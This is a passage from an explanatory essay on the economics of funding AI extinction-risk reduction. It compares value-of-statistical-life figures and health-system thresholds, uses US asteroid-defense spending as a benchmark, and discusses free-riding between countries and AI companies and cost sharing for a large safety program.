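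The charity's price also can't apply to budgets this large. At $5,000 per life, $310 billion would save 62 million people a year, which is about the number who die worldwide from all causes. Governments could fully fund the best health programs and still have most of the money left.

Health systems in rich countries also pay less for a year of life than the VSL implies. A common American threshold, which dates from the 1990s, is $50,000 for a year of life in full health. Shulman and Thornley consider it arbitrary, and updating it for inflation and growth gives more than $100,000. At $100,000, the benefit of their package is $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

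### Whether governments act on these values

Agencies use the VSL to judge regulations, but Congress doesn't have to use it when setting a budget. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines how the United States values protection from extinction by looking at what it spends on protection from asteroids.

She puts the annual risk of an asteroid destroying all or much of the country at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's program has halved it. Over ten years, this lowers each American's risk of death by 1.2 in 100,000, at a cost of about $3 billion. That is about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a danger ten years away. Per person, Europeans spend about half as much as Americans, and other countries spend almost nothing.

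But as with smoke detectors, the price of cheap protection is only a lower bound on what people would pay for it. The price of airbags, for example, doesn't show that American drivers have a VSL of only $1.2 million. To treat the cost as the value, Chevalier has to assume that NASA could have bought further reductions in risk at the same price and chose not to. She states this assumption and acknowledges that changing it would raise the implied value.

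Still, the low spending is evidence that governments won't follow the calibration, though she accepts that Jones may be right about what they ought to spend. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. A government could therefore spend 1% of GDP on a long-term danger, but spending 15% would be unprecedented outside a major war.

### Lower values in poorer countries

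In most of the world the VSL is much lower than $10 million. By the OECD's main figures, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $85,000 to an American and $2,400 to a Tanzanian. Those figures are proportional to income, so both would pay the same share of what they earn. Under the OECD's lower figure for Tanzania, the Tanzanian would pay about half that share.

The larger problem is that every country has an incentive to let others pay. By the OECD's figures, American lives make up about 13% of the money value of all lives, so the United States would get only that share of the benefit from any reduction in the risk of extinction. Chevalier expects this to be worse for AI than for asteroids, because if rich countries slow their development for safety, others could profit by going faster and raise the risk again. In the interview with Gilson, Jones says AI companies are in the same position, since each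 one reasons that the race will continue without it. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those for nuclear weapons.

Sharing the cost can make a larger program worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley imagine a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimate, this is worth $646 billion to the United States, so it should not pay for the project alone. If other countries contributed the remaining $354 billion, which is far less than the benefit to their own citizens, everyone would gain.
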